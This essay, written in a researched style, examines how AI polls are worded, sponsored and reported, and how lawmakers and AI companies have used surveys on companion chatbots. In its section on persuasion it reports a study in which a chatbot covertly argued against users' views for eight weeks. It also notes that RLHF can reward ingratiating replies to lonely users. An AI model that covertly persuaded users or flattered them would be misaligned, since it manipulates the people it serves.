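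Sponsors can present poll results misleadingly in press releases. TechNet (2025) announced that 75% of Americans want a single national AI policy, but that figure came from answers people gave after reading TechNet's arguments. The release's subheading said that Americans prefer Congress, "Not Individual States or Other Entities", to lead on AI policy. The question offered Congress, the President or someone else as answers but did not list states, and 49% chose Congress.

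The release also said that 68% think state and local authorities should not set security standards. Respondents had read that these authorities may lack the knowledge to find security weaknesses and "should not set national security standards". By dropping "national", the release turned a statement that many supporters of state laws could accept into a rejection of state laws.

Headline writers can also choose which answers to add together. The AI Policy Institute combined the 50% who would let states regulate until Congress acts with the 20% who would let them do so indefinitely, and reported that 70% want states to keep some authority. It could have added the same 50% to the 16% who would bar states at once and reported, just as accurately, that 66% are willing to see federal law take over eventually.

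Bryson Gillette's report for the Future of Life Institute classed 64% of adults as "not bought in" on superhuman AI. That group includes the 30% who think nobody should ever develop it. The rest, about 34%, would accept it once it is confirmed that it can be controlled and made safe.

### A party's poll and its critic

Blue Rose Research, which published *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), tests messages for Democrats. *Polling as Propaganda*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, calls the report a Democratic Party messaging document. ITIF has interests too, since its *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA among donors of more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. Readers can still check ITIF's complaints one by one, because the Blue Rose report prints its questions.

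ITIF is right about the last slide. It shows the increase in support for Democrats from each of over 1,000 videos, and populist messages about AI worked better than messages on other topics. The sample script includes a projection that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a figure that ITIF says has no credible basis.

It also makes a good case against the question on workers. Respondents could choose between helping people who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits technology companies' profits, and giving those companies incentives, even if that eliminates American jobs. The first option got 58% and the second 20%. The only answer that fitted people who expect AI to raise wages was "not sure", which 22% chose.

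Two other complaints are weaker. ITIF says the poll primed people by describing the economy as rigged. But Blue Rose asked about a rigged system in December 2025 and about AI and workers in a separate survey in March 2026, and the phrase about stacking the deck that ITIF quotes comes from the report's commentary. ITIF also says the report buries its most balanced finding, that 44% are optimistic about the future development of AI and 41% pessimistic, and leads with the 69% who think AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful. Both figures seem to be on the same slide, and neither is in the opening summary. On a second question on that slide, about AI's long-term impact on society, 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic. ITIF omits this result and treats the 44% as the real state of opinion.

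### Limits for minors

Polls on protecting children have some of the largest majorities and some of the least balanced questions. In the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin*, 2,000 voting-age Americans chose which of two goals Congress should put first. The options were to stop states from passing AI laws "that could burden tech companies and slow industry growth" or to protect children from harms "such as addiction, sexual exploitation, and suicide", and 90% chose protecting children.

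The institute showed the two options in random order, which is good practice but can't make a choice between companies' growth and children's lives a fair one. Only two of the 2,000 respondents said they didn't know, whereas 24% were unsure when the institute asked a plainer question about preemption two months later. The institute also found that at least nine in ten would prohibit sexual chatbots for minors. This result is more believable, because the question named a specific ban and it roughly agrees with the 82% in the poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation.

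Opposing groups have also polled on whether app stores should check users' ages. Impact Research's *New Poll Finds Overwhelming Support for Key Components* (2026) reports that 82% support a law requiring app stores to verify ages and get parents' approval before minors download apps. The Progressive Policy Institute, another Washington think tank, argues against such laws in a memo (PPI, 2025). The memo's headline finding is that only 34% of parents believe age verification by app stores *alone* will keep children safe.

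Both results can be true, because a parent can support age checks but doubt that they are enough. PPI concluded that the federal bill falls short of what Americans want, but its memo reports no question about support for the bill. These memos are written for legislators, and some reach them directly. The record of a December 2025 hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) includes poll data from another group, the Digital Childhood Alliance, alongside letters from Apple and OpenAI.

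### Public bodies as sponsors

Governments also have an interest in what polls find. The European Commission pays for the Eurobarometer, which has surveyed Europeans since the 1970s and has asked them about AI. In 2015 Martin Höpner and Bojan Jurczyk argued that its questions systematically produce answers favourable to European integration. They pointed to leading and hypothetical questions, unbalanced answer options, questions that respondents could not know enough to answer, and the removal of questions that had drawn critical answers. They thought it very unlikely that all this was accidental.

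The Eurobarometer has a partial defence. A long-running survey has to keep some awkward wording, because any change breaks the comparison with earlier years, and it has to drop some questions to make room for new ones. The Eurobarometer also interviews large samples and releases its questionnaires and individual answers to researchers, which allows critics to examine it. But this openness doesn't make a leading question neutral, so readers of its AI results should check the wording as carefully as they would in a campaign group's poll.

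### What disclosure rules reveal

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, has a code that requires members releasing results to name who paid for the research and who carried it out. If the money originally came from someone else, they must name that source too. They must also give the exact questions and answer options, including earlier questions or instructions that might reasonably affect the answers. The other required details are the population, how the pollster recruited the sample, the dates, the sample size and the weighting.

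These rules reveal a lot. Because TechNet published its whole questionnaire, anyone can find the 71% behind the 75% and see that the question about Congress left out the word "states", neither of which the press release shows.

The rules apply to the results that a sponsor makes public, so they don't oblige it to list the wordings it tried and dropped, or the polls it never released. They also don't show who wrote a question. *Accidentally Leading Respondents*, written by a pollster, describes trying to talk advocacy groups out of their habitual language, and says that a pollster doesn't always have the leverage to refuse it. It advises treating a result obtained with a client's own slogans as an upper limit on support.

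The source of a poll's funding can also stay hidden. When a think tank pays for a poll from its general budget, the think tank is the sponsor, and the poll's documents may not name its donors. ITIF lists its larger donors on its website, but other groups may not. AAPOR's code also binds only its members, and an app review site can run a poll on SurveyMonkey without joining.

Sponsors could close the largest of these gaps by publishing their full questionnaire before the interviews begin, as many medical researchers do with their trial plans. Readers could then count the questions left out of the published results.

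## Whether views hold over time and after learning more

A fair poll can still go out of date if the opinions it measures change. Stability can mean that the national average stays the same from year to year, that each person gives the same answer when asked again, or that people keep their answer after learning more about a subject or trying it themselves. Evidence of one kind of stability is weak evidence of the others.

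### National averages

Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) lists all six results. The last two columns below are calculated from those results and show the average answer under two ways of numbering the choices.

| Survey | More excited | Equally both | More concerned | Average, "equally" as 3 | Average, "equally" as 2 |
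|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 18% | 45% | 37% | 2.27 | 2.19 |
| December 2022 | 15% | 46% | 38% | 2.31 | 2.23 |
| July–August 2023 | 10% | 36% | 52% | 2.27 | 2.43 |
| August 2024 | 11% | 38% | 51% | 2.27 | 2.40 |
| June 2025 | 10% | 38% | 50% | 2.29 | 2.41 |
| June 2026 | 9% | 37% | 52% | 2.29 | 2.44 |

In Pew's surveys, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points in the first months after ChatGPT's release and has stayed between 50% and 52% since then. An average can hide this rise. *Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning with Bayesian Nonparametric Complexity Discovery* (Rafe and Das, 2026) gives the average answer as 2.27 in 2021, 2.31 in 2022 and 2.27 in 2024, which looks like almost no change. Pew's percentages produce the same averages if "more excited" counts as 1, "more concerned" as 2 and "equally" as 3, which treats people with mixed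 feelings as the most worried. Between 2021 and 2024, the excited and mixed groups each shrank by 7 points, and these changes cancel out under that numbering. If "equally" counts as 2 and "more concerned" as 3, the average rises from 2.19 to 2.40.

A national figure can also stay flat while opinion shifts within some groups or on some questions. According to Pew Research Center (2026), concern among adults 30 and over rose mainly in the first two years, while concern among adults under 30 is still rising. The share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026, although the overall balance of concern and excitement hardly changed.

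Changes in a question's wording can make its results hard to compare over time. Pew's 2021 question described AI as "computer programs" that learn human tasks, and later versions dropped that description. Concern was 37% before the change and 38% after it, so the new wording probably made little difference, unless a real change in opinion offset its effect.

A more serious break came in February 2026, when Pew dropped its definition of AI from the questionnaire and changed "Have you ever used" a chatbot to "Do you ever use" one. The share answering yes was 33% in 2024 and 49% in 2026, and Pew prints the older figure separately, with a note on how the question differed. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up should answer yes to the old question but might answer no to the new one, so the share who have ever used a chatbot has probably grown by more than 16 points. The growth in current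 use is unknown, because Pew has no earlier figure for it.

Other trackers disagree about which way opinion has moved since 2024. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) describes an automated survey that the sociologist Jason Jones runs. It recruits 11 new people a day from the Prolific platform and asks how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". By 31 May 2026 it had produced 766 daily estimates from 8,551 people. On a scale from −3 to +3, average support fell from 0.99 in the first 30 daily estimates to 0.46 in the last 30.

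In Jones's best-fitting model, support rose by 0.41 points a year until about April 2025, then fell by 0.98 points a year. Republicans became more supportive than Democrats in December 2024, a month after their party won the presidency and Congress, so some of the movement may reflect party politics.

Jones's published margins of error, about 0.05 points, look too small. If answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, the margin is about 0.16 for a group of 330 people and about 0.23 for the difference between two such groups. The fall of 0.53 is still much larger than 0.23.

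The University of South Carolina's tracker shows the opposite trend. The share of Americans who see AI's effect on society as positive grew from mid-2024 and reached a majority by December 2025, while the neutral group shrank and negative views persisted. The three trackers could all be right because they measure different things: people's feelings about AI, their support for its further development and their view of its effects. None of them shows on its own that the public is becoming more or less favorable to AI.

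The AIMS survey shows how much the choice of panel matters. Among people with an opinion, support for banning the development of sentient AI was 58% in 2021, 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. Each 4-point rise could be due to chance, but the 8-point rise probably isn't. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, also gave the 2024 survey to 1,510 people on Prolific, and 57% of them supported the ban. If the researchers had switched to Prolific that year, support would have appeared to fall five points since 2023 instead of rising four.

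An error that stays the same size cancels out when a pollster subtracts one year's result from another's. Jones's statement format probably inflates support, and Pauketat and colleagues found that Prolific users see less risk in AI than a nationally representative sample does. But neither problem would distort his trend unless its size changed over the two years.

### The same person asked twice

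The overall percentages from two polls put almost no limit on how many people changed their answers in between. Pew's results for 2024 and 2026 are nearly identical, but anywhere from 2% to 97% of Americans could have switched. The 2% is the smallest shift that turns one set of percentages into the other. The 97% is the maximum because 51% answered "more concerned" in 2024 and 52% did in 2026, which adds up to 103%, so at least 3% must have given that answer both times.

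To find out how many people switched answers, a pollster has to ask the same people again and compare each person's responses. Researchers have done this for decades with questions about politics, but no one seems to have published such a comparison for questions about AI companions.

The closest evidence comes from a forum on chatbots that Meta held with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab in October 2023, in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, also surveyed a control group of 1,108 people twice without inviting them to discuss anything. They report only average ratings for each country, on a scale from 0 to 10. But they also report which changes were statistically significant, and this allows a rough estimate of how much individual answers moved:

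standard deviation of individual changes = average change × √n / t

One proposal was that users who have been told they are talking to AI should be able to use chatbots in any way they like, "including romantic relationships". In Spain, the average rating of this proposal among 272 people rose by 0.383 points. The reported significance level implies a t-statistic between about 1.97 and 2.59, so the standard deviation of the individual changes was between 2.4 and 3.2 points. The same calculation for Brazil gives between 3.1 and 4.1 points.

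The figure would be 0 if everyone repeated their answer, and about 4.5 if everyone picked a number at random both times. Many individual ratings of chatbot romance therefore moved by several points, while the national averages moved by less than half a point. The estimate ignores the survey's weighting. It also can't distinguish people who changed their minds from people who used a vague scale differently the second time, which was Achen's objection to Converse.

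### After a weekend of discussion

The Meta forum was a deliberative poll, which surveys a sample of the public before and after its members receive balanced information and discuss an issue. The 1,545 participants read or watched briefings with arguments for and against 38 proposals. They then discussed the proposals in small video groups, where software managed the speaking order, and questioned panels of experts.

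The subject was new to many of them. The Behavioural Insights Team, which helped to run the forum, quotes a participant who had "never stopped much before to think about the topic". A reporter from Democracy Technologies watched one group discuss the proposal on romance. The first speaker had no objection as long as users were informed, and mentioned the film *Her*. Another called the idea creepy, then added that it might be a less harmful alternative to prostitution.

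The table gives the share of participants on each side before and after the forum. The "beyond control group" rows show how much further the participants' average rating moved than the control group's.

| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow informed users any use, including romance: in favour | 37.6% → 37.7% | 25.7% → 37.2% | 30.1% → 37.2% | 37.1% → 36.6% |
| Same proposal: opposed | 43.8% → 45.7% | 50.2% → 50.5% | 47.9% → 47.4% | 47.4% → 42.6% |
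| Same proposal: don't know | 6.3% → 3.7% | 13.3% → 4.6% | 8.8% → 5.8% | 10.0% → 9.4% |
| Same proposal: change beyond control group | −0.35 | +0.60 | −0.08 | +0.11 |
| Train chatbots to offer friendship only, not romance: in favour | 72.5% → 78.2% | 77.7% → 77.8% | 69.5% → 76.6% | 67.6% → 72.8% |
| Same proposal: change beyond control group | +0.32 | −0.43 | +0.24 | +0.25 |

Only the two German changes are statistically significant. In Spain, support for allowing romance rose by 7 points among people who took part in discussions, but the average rating rose just as much among people who did not. Without this control group, the rise could have been mistaken for an effect of discussion.

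In Germany, support rose by 11.5 points while opposition barely moved. The gain matches the fall in "don't know" and middle answers, so the discussion probably helped undecided people reach a view more than it changed opponents' minds. Part of the change may also be due to chance in who took part. German participants began with an average of 3.77, well below the control group's 4.83, and an unusually low starting average tends to rise on its own. They finished at 4.31, still below the control group.

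Discussion seems to have made some answers more consistent. Before the forum, 50.1% of Germans supported letting users interact with chatbots in any legal way they wished, but only 25.7% supported the proposal that specifically mentioned romance. Someone who supports the first proposal should support the second, unless they think romance with a chatbot is or ought to be illegal. The gap in support shrank from 24 points to 10 in Germany, from 20 to 10 in Spain and from 9 to 5 in the United States, but only from 28 to 26 in Brazil.

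The minimum overlap grew on another pair of proposals. After the forum, at least 16% of Brazilians favoured both limiting chatbots to friendship and letting users have romances with them, up from at least 10% before it, and the minimum also rose in the other three countries. Some of these people may have meant that companies should build chatbots for friendship but users should be free to do as they please. Others may simply have agreed with both statements.

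People rated human-like chatbots higher when users would be informed. In the control groups, the proposal to make chatbots "as humanlike as possible, even if the user is not informed" had initial average ratings between 3.5 and 4.5, compared with 5.4 to 6.0 when the user is informed. Deliberation tended to widen this gap, but few of the changes were significant. Compared with the control group, Brazilians became less favourable to human-like design for uninformed users (by 0.52), and Spaniards became more favourable to it for informed users (by 0.70).

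Support for human-like chatbots rose from 59.9% to 62.7% among Brazilian men but fell from 52.7% to 48.8% among Brazilian women, opposite changes that the national average again concealed.

Majorities in all four countries similarly approved of chatbots helping users with their human relationships only if the other person knew about the help. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants in a later Meta forum on AI agents, which can act on a user's behalf, also found such help more acceptable when the other person was informed. The wish for disclosure is probably the firmest opinion from these forums, because different people reached it on different occasions.

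The participants were probably not highly representative, although Chang and colleagues describe them that way. YouGov recruited them from its opt-in panels, and only 9.4% of the people it first interviewed took part. Before the forum, 59.5% of the American participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, whereas Pew had found three months earlier that 18% of US adults had used ChatGPT. Users and non-users gave broadly similar answers, which limits how much this difference could have skewed the results. Meta, which sells chatbots, chose the countries and sponsored the event, although an outside committee vetted the briefings.

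Even after the forum, about half of the American participants couldn't say what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate (to state false things as fact), though the share who could had risen from 34.0% to 49.6%. The results show what people like these think after one weekend with one set of briefings, not what the public will think after hearing a real political debate.

### After a persuasive chat or a vivid story

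Most people hear arguments one at a time, seldom alongside the opposing argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared two ways of delivering an argument. They gave 3,160 registered voters from three US states a chatbot to use for twelve weeks. For the last eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted into the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

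The open conversation shifted support for a basic income payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points (95% interval 17 to 25). Eight weeks of covert argument shifted it by 1 point, which could be due to chance, although a broader index of three questions showed a small effect. Covert persuasion failed mainly because there were too few opportunities for it. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, 40% of the group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income.

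The researchers chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it, and the same is probably true of laws on companion systems. If so, an argument placed just before a poll question on such laws might change the answers a lot, while the national average stays flat for years because few people ever hear the argument. The 21-point effect may also fade. Velez and colleagues measured it straight after the conversation. In a side experiment on social media, about 60% of the initial effect remained three weeks later.

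People may also change their views when a distant problem starts to feel close. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, used AI to make problems feel closer, though the risks they studied were cuts to science funding and cyberattacks on satellites. Participants told the system about their lives, and it wrote the opening of a story in which the problem affected them, such as by causing a 14-month wait for a medical specialist. It then suggested continuations as they wrote the rest. Other participants read an expert's story on the same issue or wrote with the system about something unrelated.

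The personal stories made both risks feel closer, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations compared with the expert's story. Views on policy moved by 0.54 for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding, and the effect on science funding was not significant compared with unrelated writing. The researchers had expected views on satellites to be easier to change because the subject is less politically divisive. They also measured attitudes with seven questions in the satellite study and only two in the science funding study, so part of the difference may come from the measurement.

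In the science study, policy views changed among people who knew little about the issue but hardly changed among the rest. This fits the idea that people without a settled view change their minds most easily. It also suggests that someone whose friend falls in love with a chatbot will find the subject much more personally relevant without necessarily wanting a different law.

### After years of familiarity

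Supporters of AI companions often point to online dating and in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which many people once found strange or wrong. In Pew's surveys, the share of American internet users who agreed that online dating was a good way to meet people rose from 44% in 2005 to 59% in 2013. The share who thought its users were desperate fell from 29% to 21%.

Acceptance of online dating did not grow on every question. The share of Americans who told Pew that dating sites and apps were a safe way to meet people fell from 53% in 2019 to 48% in 2022. The population of internet users grew between 2005 and 2013, so part of the earlier rise in acceptance may come from a change in who was online.

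Opinion on IVF changed faster. A Harris poll in 1969 found that a majority of Americans thought it was against God's will. In 1978, soon after the birth of Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, more than half said they would use it if they were married and couldn't have children. The two polls asked different questions, so we can't tell from them how large the shift was. Hardly anyone had personal experience of IVF in 1978, so the news of a healthy baby probably mattered more. Americans still disagree about a narrower question. In Gallup's 2024 survey, 82% called IVF morally acceptable, but only 49% said the same of destroying frozen embryos.

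Both precedents have a selection problem, because people choose them knowing how they turned out. Suppose the public dislikes 20 new practices at first and later accepts 6 of them. Accepted practices spread, so 5 of those 6 are familiar today, compared with 2 of the 14 that people kept rejecting. Someone who looks for precedents among familiar practices will find that 5 of 7, or 71%, were accepted, when the rate for all 20 was 30%.

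Acceptance of a new technology does not always grow with time. In every Gallup survey since 2001, more than eight in ten Americans have called cloning humans morally wrong. Social media became less popular after it became familiar. In Pew's surveys of American teenagers, the share who thought it had a mostly negative effect on people their age rose from 32% in 2022 to 48% in 2024.

The comparison with online dating and IVF also depends on what people object to. Both technologies offered a new way to get something most people already valued, a human partner or a child. Many critics of AI partners object to the relationship itself, so happy users would not answer their objection the way healthy babies answered fears about IVF. Supporters can reply that critics of online dating also doubted whether the relationships were real, and that people already value comfort for the lonely.

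So far, Americans have not become less concerned about AI as they have used it more. Chatbot use grew substantially between 2024 and 2026, while the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI went from 51% to 52%. Adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support more than older people do, but Pew Research Center's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) shows that they have become less excited and more concerned. Pew's percentages can't rule out that some regular users became more comfortable with AI while other people grew more worried.

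## How labs and regulators use polls on companion systems

Lawmakers who want to regulate companion systems have argued mostly from individual tragedies, especially the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. They cite surveys mainly to show that many people use these products, and they sometimes misstate what a survey measured.

### California's companion law

California's SB 243 became law on October 13, 2025, according to CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025). It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, tell people that the chatbot is AI if they could reasonably mistake it for a human, and remind users they know to be minors to take a break every three hours.

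Legislative staff write an analysis of each bill before members vote, which shows what evidence lawmakers were given. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025), written for a hearing on July 8, 2025, cited two studies of users. In the first, from the MIT Media Lab, about 12% of users had turned to companion chatbots because of loneliness and 14% for mental health or personal issues. The second was a "survey of 1,000 ChatGPT users", in which the few who used it as a companion reported more loneliness and less social contact. Staff cited both again in September in the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), whose footnotes cite an article in Scientific American instead of the studies.

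The 12% seems to come from a study of 404 regular users of companion apps, so it represents about 48 people. It shows why some existing users had started, and the committee presented it that way. The second description is less accurate. It seems to refer to a four-week randomised trial of 981 people that the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published in March 2025. That trial linked loneliness to heavier use of ChatGPT for any purpose, not to using it as a companion. The researchers did not control how much people used the chatbot, so lonelier people may simply have used it more.

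The best-known figure, Common Sense Media's 72% of teenagers, came out on July 16, the day after the bill passed its second Assembly hearing, as Government Technology reported. Common Sense Media supported the bill, yet the last analysis before the final vote in September, California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025), gave no survey figures and referred only to "many studies and reports" on how addictive the chatbots are. California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 243* (2025) based its case largely on the deaths of a boy in Florida and a man in Belgium and the decline of a teenager in Texas. SB 243 is therefore poor evidence that polls drive legislation.

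Better data could have helped lawmakers assess the opponents' objections. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, doubted that addiction to chatbots was "of such a magnitude" that the state should restrict how adults use them. TechNet objected that the definition of a companion chatbot still covered general-purpose models. Lawmakers could have asked how many adults use chatbots compulsively, and whether those adults use a general-purpose chatbot like ChatGPT or a companion app like Replika, but neither floor analysis included an estimate.

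From July 2027, the law will require operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits and counts of how often users expressed suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject. Referral counts are harder to interpret because they can rise when more users are in distress, when a product gains users or when a company gets better at detecting distress.

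### From "AI powered chatbots" to "companion chatbots"

In July 2026 the same California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered two bills that would go further than SB 243. Its analyses, *SB 300* (2026) and *SB 1119* (2026), use an identical sentence to state that roughly half of teens report using companion chatbots, 24% of them at least weekly and 11% daily. Both credit a report by Minnesota's attorney general.

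The February 2025 report from the Office of the Minnesota Attorney General gives those numbers for "AI powered chatbots", a category that includes asking ChatGPT for help with homework. It says roughly half of teens used them. It describes the 24% inconsistently, as weekly use in one place and as use "several times per week" in another. The 24% figure appears to come from a 2024 Common Sense Media survey, so it had passed through two government offices and was about two years old when California's lawmakers read it.

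Pew's survey of teenagers suggests how much the change in wording matters. About 19% of the teenagers who used chatbots had turned to them for emotional support or advice. If half of all teenagers use chatbots, that is roughly 10% of all teenagers, a fifth of the committee's figure.

The committee has a partial defence, because SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as one "capable of meeting a user's social needs", and both analyses explain that ChatGPT and Gemini can qualify. Under that definition, a teenager who only asks ChatGPT about algebra may be using a companion chatbot. But the committee's next sentence is about emotional comfort and romantic exploration, so most readers will assume that half of teenagers use chatbots for those things.

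Common Sense Media has also used its own survey to argue for legislation. In May 2026, after the Assembly passed a related bill, AB 2023, the group's chief executive said that "most teens have already used AI companion chatbots" (Common Sense Media, *Statement on California Assembly Passage of AB 2023*, 2026). The claim matches the survey's question, though only a third of the teenagers reported any social use.

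### The GUARD Act

The federal GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. The version in the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) opens with five findings by Congress, including that the products can "manipulate emotions" and expose children to grooming, addiction and self-harm. None of the findings cites a survey or gives a number.

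The committee that amended the bill changed the subject of those findings from "artificial intelligence chatbots" to "artificial intelligence companions" and left the sentences otherwise nearly the same. The change fits the amended bill, which limits age verification to companions, but Congress added no evidence that the claims hold for this narrower group of products.

The amended definition covers chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and that also show affection, respond to users' emotional disclosures, or present a lasting persona as a character or social being. No published poll seems to have measured use by that definition. Pew's figure of 12%, for teenagers who had sought emotional support or advice from chatbots, probably fits it better than the 72%, but leaves out teenagers who only role-play with fictional characters.

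The bill's sponsor, Senator Josh Hawley, did use a statistic in public. *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025) quotes him as saying that "more than seventy percent of American children are now using" such products. If he meant the 72% from Common Sense Media, he misstated it, because the survey covered only teenagers aged 13 to 17 and the figure includes anyone who had ever used a companion. If he meant AI of any kind, he may have been right. Common Sense Media (2026) later found that 86% of children aged 9 to 17 used AI, although that includes search summaries.

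The GUARD Act was still waiting for a full Senate vote at the end of June 2026, when ITIF published *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026). ITIF objected that the bill tramples free speech and cuts parents out of the decision. No usage figure could settle these objections. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027.

### Regulators that gather evidence in other ways

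New York passed its companion law in its May 2025 state budget, two months before Common Sense Media published its 72% figure, so that survey cannot have influenced the law. The law took effect in November 2025 and, like California's, requires operators to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they are talking to a machine.

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from users' attention. The commission can demand internal documents and usage data, which are better evidence of behaviour than poll answers. The public can check only the evidence that the commission releases.

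Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, has cited anecdotal reports of children as young as 10 spending up to five hours a day with AI companions. Such reports show that heavy use happens but not how common it is. Australian industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require companion services to keep children away from sexual content and self-harm material.

China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025 and invited public comments. Such a consultation can reveal practical problems that nobody thought to ask about, but responses come only from people who choose to write in, so counting the comments for and against a rule would be a poor way to measure public opinion.

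In 2026, Virginia's legislature sent two chatbot bills to JCOTS, an advisory commission, for study. JCOTS's *Supplementary Report* (2026) recommends laws that make companies more transparent in order to "build the evidence base", reviews of each law's effects after it passes, and engagement with affected communities. California's SB 1119 would similarly have operators base their risk assessments partly on data from actual use, and would give approved researchers access to anonymised audit data.

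### How AI companies consult the public

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. In August 2025, it reported that it had asked about 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to sensitive requests and explain their choices. OpenAI found that these rankings broadly agreed with the Model Spec, and it changed some passages where they did not. It said that allowing pornographic content for consenting adults fitted its intentions but needed more research and product work.

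Two months later its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow "erotica for verified adults". He justified this on the principle of treating adults like adults and did not mention the public exercise. A company that followed national opinion might have decided otherwise, since 61% of American voters in the February 2025 poll disagreed that it was acceptable for companies to offer romantic or erotic chatbots. The exercise and the poll are not directly comparable, because people who rank answers to one adult's request are judging those answers, while the voters were judging a whole line of business.

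Anthropic ran a similar exercise with the Collective Intelligence Project in 2023. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. The rules were written for chatbots in general, not companion systems specifically. Participants could agree, disagree or pass, so people without a view didn't have to choose a side. But the format may have encouraged people to agree with whatever was proposed, as agree-or-disagree questions do.

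The Collective Intelligence Project asks about AI relationships in Global Dialogues, its repeated international surveys. It found that nearly one in five people accept romance with an AI, but that figure alone gives a company little guidance. A developer could cite it as a reason to permit romantic conversations for adults who ask for them, or to make the chatbot decline them by default. To choose, the developer would have to ask people about the particular behaviour, as Meta did at its 2023 forum when it asked whether chatbots should offer friendship but not romance.

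Companies have changed companion features mostly in response to lawsuits and bad publicity. The SB 1119 analysis lists measures by six companies, including Character.AI's ban on users under 18, Meta's parental controls and OpenAI's linked accounts for parents and teenagers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed these measures to lawsuits and growing concern over harm to children, and mentioned no poll. Character.AI's October 2025 announcement cited news reports and questions from regulators.

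Polls may still have had an indirect effect by adding to that concern. Common Sense Media, which published the most quoted survey, sponsored a California bill in 2025 that the governor vetoed. It then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots and children, but they dropped the measure after child safety groups and others criticised it.

### Ratings of chatbot answers

Companies also learn what people like from ratings of chatbot answers, a much larger source than polls. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a chatbot's answers, and the company trains a second model to predict their ratings. It then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If raters prefer an answer that tells a lonely user "I missed you" to one that suggests calling a friend, the chatbot will give more answers like the first.

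In *Position* (April 2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argued that many of these ratings are not preferences. They drew on Converse and Zaller, and listed emotional support among the subjects on which raters are likely to lack settled views. To test this, they looked in two public datasets for cases where one person had rated nearly the same thing twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (36%) were.

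In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent pairs involved exactly the same prompt, answer and model. The researchers sorted these by the likely cause:

| Likely cause | Cases | Example of one person's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| No view to report (non-attitude) | 25 | A chatbot's reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| View made up on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
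| Mistake in doing the task | 4 | A chatbot that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 | A chatbot agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good: 63 and 85 |

The 25 non-attitudes are 57% of the 44 cases, but the researchers selected those cases because the ratings differed. The same 25 are about 4% of all 683 pairs. PRISM's participants also rated several models' answers side by side, so a greeting's score may have depended on the other greetings shown with it.

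PluriHarms contains people's ratings of how harmful requests to a chatbot are. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. People who were more consistent than average rated requests 13 points more harmful than the others did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of requests.

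They treat this as a sign that unstable ratings make results more lenient. But part of it may come from the scale. Someone who rates every dangerous request 95 can never be inconsistent by 15 points, while someone who uses the middle of the scale easily can. Removing inconsistent raters may therefore remove people with moderate views as well as people with no views.

Defenders of current practice reply that random errors average out over many ratings, that better statistical models can account for the rest, and that careless raters explain much of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the errors tend to go in one direction, and that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks. But they acknowledge that nobody has shown that filtering ratings this way produces a better model, and they want companies to keep using RLHF but test the ratings first. Companies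 could start testing at little cost by repeating a small share of the items.

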